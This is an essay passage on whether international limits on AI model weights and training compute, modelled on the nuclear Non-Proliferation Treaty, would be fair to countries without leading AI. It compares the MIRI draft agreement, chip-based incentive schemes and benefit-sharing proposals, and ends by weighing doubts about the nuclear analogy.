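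The record since 1970 fits both views. India, Pakistan and South Africa built their first bombs while outside the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the NPT and its inspections. A supporter will credit the inspections, and a critic will say that the countries determined to have a bomb stayed out or left.

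Statistical studies disagree on whether NPT membership is linked to less proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a count by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. Of 13 quantitative studies, six found that membership went with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The data are poor because governments hide weapons programmes, and nobody knows exactly when many of them began or ended. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two cases can change a result.

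The worse problem is that countries choose whether to join. Bressler distinguishes a country that never wanted the bomb, and loses nothing by signing, from one that wanted it but signed under pressure and then found that inspections made the project too risky. In other countries, one government signs and its successor regrets it but cannot expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All of these countries appear in the data as members without a bomb, although the treaty changed the behaviour of only some of them, and all have reason to claim that they never wanted one.

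Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get around this in a 2016 paper. They estimated from a country's circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then matched cases that were similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent a year among non-members and 1.14 percent among members. If those were constant and independent yearly chances of starting a programme, about three quarters of non-members would start one within twenty years, compared with about a fifth of members.

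This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty had a large effect, but the matching is only as accurate as the measures it uses. A government that secretly wants a bomb tries to look like one that does not, so the model may have paired countries with quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and their tests suggest that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Bressler accepts that, but thinks nobody may ever be able to prove that the treaty caused the difference, because no one can assign countries to it at random.

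Case histories give some reason to think that the treaty did more than screen. IAEA inspections helped to expose the North Korean and Iranian programmes, and other governments used the information to impose sanctions and make threats. But the inspectors failed badly in Iraq. In 1991, coalition forces found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test. The agency then tightened its rules but still largely missed a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007.

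Some critics think governments have weakened the treaty by how they interpret it. Sokolski, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation*, finds it hard to see why the NPT, as currently interpreted, deserves much support as a non-proliferation treaty. He objects to an interpretation of Article IV, the peaceful-technology clause, that Iran, the United States and most other governments share.

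The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, though nobody can measure by how much with confidence. That record gives defenders of limits on AI weights only modest support. The NPT had an easier task, because most governments had little use for a bomb, while nearly all want capable AI.

### A cap that binds the holders

Four countries have built their first nuclear bombs since the NPT came into force, and the treaty's supporters still count it as a success. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) do not think humanity could risk a similar record with artificial superintelligence. They define it as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they regard the creation of even one as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, exempting the leading countries makes no sense, because a superintelligence built in California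 would be as dangerous as one built anywhere else.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose a common cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Their draft text of fifteen articles is an example of what governments could sign, and they describe its numbers as guesses. They modelled parts of it on the NPT, but Article I forbids every party, including the United States and China, to develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so.

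The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the authorities' approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need no permission. Leading companies had already exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. No company could lawfully repeat GPT-4's training run unless the authorities granted an exemption.

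The authorities would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares that many to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At realistic speeds, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the prohibition threshold of 10^24 in two years. A small owner could therefore cross the first but would struggle to cross the second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the prohibition threshold in less than three hours.

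Better algorithms would undermine the cap because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient training methods and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would continue.

### What happens to existing models and published weights

The draft does not require anyone to delete a model, so companies could keep running the ones they have and customers could keep using them. But it treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and prohibits it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Companies could therefore make only limited improvements to their strongest models.

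None of the fifteen articles forbids publishing a model's weights. Article VIII bars parties from publishing prohibited research or providing "controlled tools" for it, and a strict authority might try to treat a weights file as such a tool. Otherwise a developer could publish any model it lawfully trained. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. Elsewhere they recommend that the United States work with China on standards for open weights that address risks from biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but they list this as preparation for an agreement and do not include it in the agreement's text.

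Unlike a limit on weights, the cap therefore restrains the holders and leaves publication mostly alone. It also does little about the misuse of models that already exist. Removing a published model's refusals takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, so the draft would not even require the user to report the training. Someone mainly worried that criminals will misuse today's open models would still want a limit on weights, and would still need the argument for accepting inequality.

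However, like any common cap, it would make possession less unequal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up America's technological lead. Some inequality would remain because the strongest private models would stay private. Under Article XIII, parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. Most of the chips would also stay in place, with the same owners.

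### Who decides

Decision-making would still be unequal, in some respects more so than under the NPT. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that runs the inspections and adjusts the thresholds, and either country could veto that body's decisions.

| Question | NPT | MIRI draft |
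|---|---|---|
| Who must accept inspection? | Only the non-nuclear states | Every party, including the United States and China |
| Who oversees the inspectors? | The IAEA's board of 35 countries | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Who approves permitted work? | Members accept safeguards but need no other member's approval to build a reactor | American and Chinese inspectors must each approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP |
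| Who can amend the text? | A majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states | The council alone; other parties may make recommendations |
| What must a country do to leave? | Give three months' notice | Give twelve months' notice, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The inspectors' veto also applies to the two leading countries, so a Chinese official could stop a training run in California. A Kenyan official would have no such veto, and a Kenyan university would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing for a run of the same size. The rule on chipmaking equipment is also unequal. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but selling the machines that make chips would require the council's consensus, so a country that wanted its own chip industry would need both current leaders to agree.

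Any party could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to watch the other, and the draft gives only those two countries a right to all the information the technical body receives.

MIRI's defence of this arrangement is mostly practical. The United States and China lead the field, no agreement can work without them, and a small council can react quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So other countries must comply for the agreement to work, but they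 do not have to help govern it. An earlier draft gave more of the work to a central international authority, while the current one leaves most of the checking to the leading states.

Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or influence over AI development may later join the council, but in the newer summary it consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two founders. The researchers also argue that the alternative would concentrate power far more, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

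That is a serious argument for the cap, but it does not show that two governments should run it. The rule would stay equal only as long as both of them wanted it to. They could agree to raise the threshold, which would first benefit the countries with the most chips. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for activities that its head considered safe, unless the council objected. Araújo Castro, who wanted countries to become equals before making concessions for the common good, would have recognised the problem. It is also uncertain whether the two governments would restrain themselves in the first place, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

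Countries would also have much less freedom to stay out than India, Pakistan and Israel had with the NPT. Article I denies non-parties the right to carry out supervised AI activities or own the chips for them, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse any request to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Non-parties could still rent computing power or use models over the internet, although Scher and colleagues say that the coalition could cut off both if necessary. Article XII authorises any party, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against a state that is trying to build a superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined, though only a few parties have the means to do so.

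Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join. To a government with no chip industry, it would look more like a threat, which weakens any later claim that the country joined by choice. The government might join anyway and be glad that its neighbours had joined too, as many countries were with the NPT.

Some supporters of a cap want to take the initiative away from the superpowers. In a LessWrong post, eva b proposes a coalition of middle powers that would pressure all other countries, including the superpowers, into accepting limits. Members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The proposal is meant to complement a system of checks such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, so it leaves out Article III, which creates the council. But Articles IV and IX give special roles to American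 and Chinese inspectors, so a middle-power coalition would have to rewrite them to use them.

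## The proposed trade: restraint in exchange for AI's benefits

Under the MIRI draft, a government's most immediate reason to sign would be that staying out would make it hard to buy chips. Other proposals copy the nuclear bargain more closely. They would give some of AI's benefits to countries that go without the strongest AI or accept controls on building it, much as Article IV of the NPT promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounce nuclear weapons.

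Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* why a reward might be necessary. All states may be safer if everyone follows common safety standards, but each can gain by ignoring them, and a country with a small AI industry may fear that signing an agreement will keep its industry small. Making AI's benefits conditional on signing gives the country a reason to accept that risk. Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the country gives up, what it would have had without signing, and who can take the benefits back.

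### A club that compensates outsiders

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a regime they call "NPT+". A few major powers would hold the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. They would compensate everyone else, who would not hold it, with economic help and access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

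The holders would give up little. They would promise not to spread the technology, and they might tell one another about their military doctrines, but nobody would inspect their laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because major powers are more willing to support rules that protect their lead than rules that threaten it. Cheating would also matter less, just as the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

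They accept most of the haves-and-have-nots charge. NPT+ would entrench the divide between great and small powers, they write, and guaranteed access could soften this, but there is probably no way to avoid a stratified world if only some nations hold the technology. They add that small countries already depend on big ones because AI rewards size, and that this will probably continue with or without a treaty. Compensation therefore helps protect the regime. Excluded countries that get too little will protest and try to weaken it, and companies in the holder countries will help because they want to sell to them. After the Cold War, this kind of pressure turned CoCom, the West's strict embargo on technology exports to the communist bloc, into the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

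The trade also assumes that people can enjoy AI's benefits without possessing the technology or its main inputs, which Emery-Xu and colleagues leave as an open question. If ordinary economies come to depend on the same chips that advanced AI needs, they think a regime restricting those chips will be difficult or impossible to build. Published weights cause a more direct problem. Running a model takes much less equipment than training it, so a country that could download a model as good as the holders' own would not need their API. NPT+ would therefore have to keep the strongest weights private, or the holders would have little to trade. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether NPT+, an inspected limit on development, or an international monopoly would work best.

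### Chips as reward and penalty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet a set of safeguards. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which bars members from supplying nuclear material to a non-nuclear state without inspections. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its most powerful models, keep track of its chips and let an international agency check its compliance. A country that stopped complying would lose its supply but could regain it by complying again.

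Losing the supply would hurt because chips go out of date within a few years or less, so no country can rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. It would need active help from only a few suppliers, which are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Later chips might work only while they kept receiving a signed certificate, which would let a supplier disable them after the sale.

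This is a weak reward because the country would still pay for the chips, and many countries can already buy them. The agreement would mostly attach a condition to an existing purchase. Belfield expects critics to call it unfair for the same reasons they call the NPT unfair, and expects big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it if they lack the required regulation. China would have more to gain, at least in principle, because American export controls already cut it off from the chips and the agreement would give it a way to get those controls loosened.

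The short-lived US export rule of January 2025 was a cruder version of this trade. It let the American government sort every country into one of three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under Belfield's proposed agreement, any country could qualify by meeting the safeguards, which is an improvement if the agency judges fairly. But he thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

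The agreement controls hardware but not model files, so a country refused new chips could still download a published model and run it on the hardware it had. Belfield would deal with risky models through national law, under which regulators could eventually decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model at all. That power would presumably cover publishing the model's weights.

O'Keefe (2024), who used to work at OpenAI, uses the same leverage over chips but offers more in *Chips for Peace*, whose title recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share the benefits, and keep non-members from getting high-risk systems. The countries that gained most from AI would have to pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Most states that accepted the package could join, although O'Keefe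 leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

He wants the countries that receive the benefits to help decide from the start what the package includes. They might choose subsidised access to models, help adapting a model to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to both the hardware and the software.

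O'Keefe is the most specific of the three about weights. A model would fall outside the agreement if tests showed that it had no capabilities that contributed much to large-scale risks, and each country could then decide whether developers might publish it. For dangerous models, members would have clear rules on whether and how anyone could deploy them, would protect the weights against theft, and could restrict the export of those weights. Members could do nothing about dangerous weights that were already public.

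### An agency with two jobs

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA eventually. The agency would inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how companies deployed the resulting systems. They wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build weaker models without licences or audits. Belfield notes that the Pope, the UN secretary-general and several states also called for such an agency that year.

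OpenAI's leaders described an inspectorate and did not say what a country without a laboratory would get from it. The IAEA is also charged with spreading the benefits of atomic energy, and Belfield wants an AI agency to do both jobs. Besides setting standards and monitoring the largest training runs, it would help countries build computing infrastructure and skills and run joint projects for the public good. He points out that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA.

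An agency can share only what its members give it, so *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the possibility of a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body with advanced AI of its own. It could offer membership and access to its safe technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI, and it could use that technology to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. The members would decide together whom to cut off, so no single company or government could do it alone. The difficulty is cost, since Belfield expects a data centre for the largest training runs of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Only rich members could pay that, and they would probably expect the most say.

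### What the holders could give

Dennis and colleagues, who aren't promoting a treaty of their own, sort the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. The differences matter because some of these benefits stay with the country that receives them and others don't.

Served access is the easiest to give and to withdraw. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, or governments could subsidise the price. But most countries can already buy it. By Dennis and colleagues' list, ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states in January 2025, including China. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI anyway, since prices for access to advanced models are falling fast. A treaty that promises access therefore adds something only if it promises a lower price,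 a better model or a service that nobody will cut off. Companies may also withhold the deeper access that some useful applications need, for fear that customers will imitate their models.

Computing power is more flexible, because a country can use it to train a model, adapt one or simply run one. A country keeps the chips it is given, although they age. With cloud computing, the user works on somebody else's machines, and the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Dennis and colleagues list this control as an advantage, though recipients might disagree. Countries could also share a pool of machines, as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing power in poorer countries, with clear rules on who qualifies and contracts that protect users' data.

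Weights below the threshold are the only finished AI systems on this list that nobody can take back. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and Dennis and colleagues list publication as one way to share access. A limit on weights therefore fits poorly with benefit sharing, because it removes one of the benefits. A treaty that leaves weaker models alone gives countries nothing they did not already have, though its supporters may present those models as part of the reward.

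Training experts also gives a country lasting expertise, provided they stay. Only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022. The IAEA runs technical cooperation projects for nuclear energy, and a similar programme for AI would need to create jobs as well as offer courses.

Money gives the recipient the most choice. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, its head, Anne Bouverot, called for a 500-million-euro fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Cash would not give a country influence over how AI develops. It might still do more good than a model, because about a third of the world's population lacks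 reliable internet access, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Holders worry most about sharing the goods that would make a country most independent. O'Keefe fears that a member could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology with a country that is slightly behind might tempt it to join the race, whereas a credible promise of money or useful products might persuade it to invest less in its own AI. The research centre CNAS (2025) similarly recommends that the American government support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for large computing facilities under their own control. A government that wants independence would be right to examine such offers closely.

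| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who receives what | Who can withdraw it | What happens to published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Outsiders give up the most advanced AI; holders promise not to spread it and accept norms of use | Outsiders get economic help and API access | The holders | The strongest weights would have to stay private |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Importers accept safeguards and track their chips; exporters lose sales to countries that refuse | Compliant countries may buy the best chips | The exporting members | The agreement does not cover them; national regulators could stop risky releases |
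| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Members regulate advanced AI; those that gain most pay for the benefits | Members, especially poorer ones, get access, computing capacity, training or cash | The other members, by expulsion | Members control high-risk weights and leave the rest to national law |
| An agency like the IAEA (OpenAI's leaders; Belfield) | Developers and their governments accept inspection | Nothing specific in OpenAI's version; skills and infrastructure in Belfield's | The states that fund it | OpenAI's version leaves models below the threshold free |
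| Benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Depends on the conditions attached | Resources, access or money | The giver, except for goods already handed over | Publication is one way to share |

### China's rival offer

China offers AI to poorer countries without asking them to support a limit on weights. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative named "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles and promised AI infrastructure, products and services to low- and middle-income countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The organization was founded in Shanghai a year later. Xi Jinping has also made an open-source AI proposal to the BRICS countries, which include Brazil and India, both early critics of the NPT.

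China's offer is credible because its companies already publish open models, whereas an organization or a proposal supplies nothing by itself. In 2024, O'Keefe warned that Chips for Peace might have to compete with China's more laissez-faire offers of technological aid.

China has its own reasons for generosity. Dennis and colleagues observe that both leading powers can use AI's benefits to win support for their views on how the world should govern it. Recipient countries also have no say over what Chinese companies publish next, and Beijing may one day restrict its own models. But a country that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever happens to its relationship with China, and none of the American-led proposals would guarantee that for a model above the threshold.

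The United States can offer chips, which open weights do not include and which many governments want badly enough to overlook old quarrels. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But both countries are rich, and a poorer country has less to invest and would have less reason to expect the same terms.

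### One country's choice

A middle-income country of 50 million people, with decent universities but no company able to train a leading model, might want AI for its hospitals, schools and tax office. Its government could sign a treaty that bans publishing the weights of strong models and guarantees access to hosted models in return, or it could stay out and use free weights from abroad.

The numbers in this example are invented to show what the country's decision depends on. Suppose that served access to the best models is worth $1 billion a year to the country, and that a free, somewhat weaker open-weight model, which the country must run itself, is worth $800 million a year. Suppose also that in one year out of ten, a supplier or its government cuts off the service for the whole year. Today the country can buy served access and fall back on the open model during a cutoff.

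| Arrangement | Expected value per year |
|---|---|
| No treaty: served access, with an open model as fallback | 0.9 × $1,000m + 0.1 × $800m = $980m |
| Sign: served access, no open model | 0.9 × $1,000m = $900m |
| Sign: served access, with a weaker open model (worth $600m) still allowed | 0.9 × $1,000m + 0.1 × $600m = $960m |
| Sign: no open model, but the service fails only one year in fifty | 0.98 × $1,000m = $980m |
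| Stay out: open model only, because members refuse to sell access | $800m |

On these figures, giving up open weights costs the country $80 million a year, even though it rarely uses them. If the treaty allows weaker open models, the cost falls to $20 million. A service five times as reliable would make up the whole loss.

The last row shows how a treaty could attract members without making them better off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which states that want certification must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, much as the EU bars AI systems that break its rules from its market. If members refuse to sell served access to outsiders, the country will sign, because it would have $900 million as a member and $800 million as an outsider. It will still be $80 million worse off than before the treaty was proposed, though the holders can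 say that it joined freely.

Staying out would be more attractive if some members kept selling to outsiders, as some exporters probably would. A country that stayed out would also need chips to run its models. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so running one copy of a model with a trillion weights would take at least thirteen. Sixteen would be a practical number, and even the MIRI draft would let anybody own that many without declaring them. That could be enough for a ministry, but serving the whole country would take many more, so a chip embargo could matter even to a government that used only Chinese models.

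The calculation leaves out the cost of inspections and the benefit of keeping strong models away from criminals and hostile neighbours. That benefit depends mainly on whether the countries that publish strong models sign. If the United States and China both stopped publishing them, our country would be safer from misuse whether or not it signed, but if China kept publishing them, its signature would protect nobody.

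A country that cannot train a leading AI model is limited in what it can ask for in return for restraint. In 1968 West Germany or Sweden could have built a bomb, so other countries had reason to offer them something for holding back. A country without that kind of capability could still promise not to become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", hosting data centres for companies that want to escape the rules, and not to let people run banned weights on its territory. A country with cheap electricity and plenty of capital could demand a lot in return for these promises, but a poor country with frequent power cuts could not.

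### What a treaty would have to offer

To compete with free weights, a treaty would have to give countries something they do not. Served access would not be enough, since countries can already buy it. Machines to run the models would help most, because free weights are useless without them. O'Keefe's reserved computing capacity comes closest to this, and it would be more valuable on the country's own territory than in Virginia. Engineers who could run and adapt the models would also be useful, even if the treaty later collapsed.

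The treaty would also need a high threshold, so that countries kept a decent fallback. In the example, raising the value of the permitted open model from $600 million to $700 million would cut the cost of signing from $20 million to $10 million. Holders might find that cheaper than paying compensation every year, but it would let more capable models reach the people they worry about. If the limit is meant to prevent misuse, holders cannot raise the threshold very far and will have to compensate countries with machines and money instead.

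If China signed, the free alternative would gradually disappear, because the models already in circulation would age and nobody could lawfully publish stronger ones. This would solve the holders' problem of competing with Chinese weights, but non-holders would lose their best bargaining position. They therefore have good reason to settle the benefits before Washington and Beijing agree on a limit. If they waited, the country in the example would fall from $980 million to $900 million a year whether it signed or not, and nobody would have to make up the difference.

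## The doubt: does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Nearly every plan for offering AI's benefits in exchange for restraint borrows a treaty, an agency or a slogan from nuclear history. People who call such plans unfair borrow from it too, because a phrase like "nuclear apartheid" has little force unless strong AI models resemble bombs. Other analysts think both sides are using the wrong precedent. Even if they are right, that does not settle whether a limit on weights would be fair, because some differences between the two technologies make such a limit look worse than the NPT and others make it look better.

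### The case against the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison outright in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important use of splitting the atom is a weapon. Suppliers can withhold enriched uranium and plutonium, but no AI input can be withheld as reliably. A state either has the bomb or lacks it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical measures.

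In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept more of the nuclear comparison. Both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and they estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI models. But they think governments will find it next to impossible to stop a finished model from spreading, so they would rather regulate how states behave.

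A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 doubts that nuclear controls worked as well as people remember. By Minval's account, it attributes much of the restraint to superpower pressure and cost. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes after Washington offered them protection and trade and threatened to end military support. Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the expense. The essay also credits luck for the absence of nuclear war, which gives Digi24's Romanian summary its title, *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("luck can run out"). If threats and guarantees were the main reasons for restraint, the promise of peaceful technology in Article IV may have been the least effective part of the nuclear bargain, yet most of the proposed trades imitate that part.

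Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison after reviewing 43 works that use it. The researchers she reviewed know well how AI differs from nuclear weapons. They mostly use nuclear history to describe rivalry between states, to draw warnings, and to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

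One of those warnings bears directly on the charge. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union, which would soon have nuclear weapons of its own, rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On Boudreaux and colleagues' account, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries out. The have-nots' complaint is therefore older than the treaty, and the Soviet Union was the first government to act on it.

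### Cheap to copy and useful everywhere

Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, and holders who shared one would still have it, though they would lose sales. This strengthens the charge that limits on weights divide the world into haves and have-nots. Article V of the NPT let nuclear states bill for peaceful explosions but not for the research behind them. Under the same rule, weights would be almost free.

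Criminals can copy a model's weights as easily as anyone else, and how much that supports a ban on publishing them depends on the model. If the worst people can do with it is send better spam, a ban looks like protection for the companies that sell access. If it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the ease of copying is the best reason for a ban.

Being refused AI would also harm a country more than being refused a reactor. Horowitz and Kahn observe that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country without it can burn gas or put up solar panels. AI may soon be used throughout hospitals, banks and armies, and it has no comparable substitute. But a publication ban would deny countries only their own copies of the strongest models, not AI as a whole.

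Because AI has so many uses, a limit would also restrict a great deal of harmless activity to prevent a smaller amount of harm. Horowitz and Kahn point out that having more physicists with doctorates makes it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates as weapons. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a doctorate takes years, while a million people can download a model in a week. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote in June 2025 that nobody yet knew whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real or hypothetical danger. The evidence on hacking has become stronger since then. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, describes how Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group so that trusted users could repair software flaws, and she treats July's attack on Hugging Face as a sign of how hard advanced models are to contain.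 Neither case provides much evidence about pathogens.

Gibbons concludes that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, their owners should guard them as carefully as states guard warheads. That condition matters to non-holders. In 1968 every government knew what an atomic bomb does to a city, but AI has had no Hiroshima, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay points out, though it adds that the world cannot afford to wait for one. For now, a country that gives up strong weights has to believe in a danger it has not seen, largely on the word of companies and governments that will keep the models. Araújo Castro made much the same complaint about pollution. This difference from nuclear weapons plainly supports the charge.

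### Nobody can count published weights

Part of a nuclear inspector's job is to weigh uranium and plutonium, compare the totals with a state's records and ask about anything missing. Klyman and Piliero point out that it is also fairly easy to notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. Copying a weights file leaves nothing missing from anyone's stock for inspectors to find. According to the English text of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, as quoted by Gibbons, the public release of such a capability has "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world.

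This makes a limit on weights much more fragile than the NPT. When North Korea built a bomb, the world had one more nuclear state, but the other members' promises still held. If a single developer publishes a model above the threshold, the limit stops working for that model in every country. The defence therefore works only if every capable developer complies, including those in countries that never signed. In 2025 Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts this with DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download and which scored higher on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but one company's caution clearly does little to stop others from publishing their models.

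The same fragility weakens the charge, because a limit that leaks would delay the have-nots more than it excluded them. Anyone who argues that a ban is futile and also that it would keep the world's hierarchy in place needs to explain how both can be true. One answer is that hospitals, universities and ministries would obey the ban while criminals ignored it. That would be the worst outcome for non-holders, and it is quite plausible, since a public hospital cannot easily run software that its government has banned.

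Chips may partly stand in for uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. But Horowitz and Kahn probably overstate the contrast with uranium. Dozens of countries have uranium ore, but only a few could enrich it, and enrichment is an industrial skill, like chipmaking. That skill spread too, when Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s.

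The researchers Hatz reviews disagree about how well chips can stand in for uranium in the comparison. Sastry and colleagues support controls on chips but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, and that publishing trained weights could undermine any control on hardware. Baker thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors already handle if they concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

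But relying on chips would make the rule less fair. A ban on publishing weights applies directly to the few developers able to train strong models, while chip controls affect every country that wants a large data centre, even for weather forecasts. The more effectively chips fill the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls, the more a limit on weights becomes a limit on building AI. The charge of dividing the world into haves and have-nots is strongest against that kind of limit.

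Horowitz and Kahn also raise the possibility that open models a little behind the best are good enough for most businesses, most crimes and most military work. That would weaken both sides' arguments, because a limit at the frontier would then deprive non-holders of little but also provide little protection.

### Can developers leave the dangerous part out?

A columnist in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad argues that Americans treat the strongest models like nuclear weapons, while China treats its companies' models like nuclear energy, a less dangerous technology that it can share and sell to win allies. The columnist suspects that China would change its mind if its models overtook America's. By analogy, Article I of the NPT would keep a model that resembles a warhead with its owner, and Article IV would call for the "fullest possible exchange" of one that resembles a reactor.

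Klyman and Piliero think nobody can sort AI models into peaceful and harmful ones, because no single capability or mode separates the two. A system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Nuclear suppliers have an easier choice, because they can sell a reactor and its fuel without selling the means to make bomb material. The United States has pursued such arrangements with nearly 50 countries.

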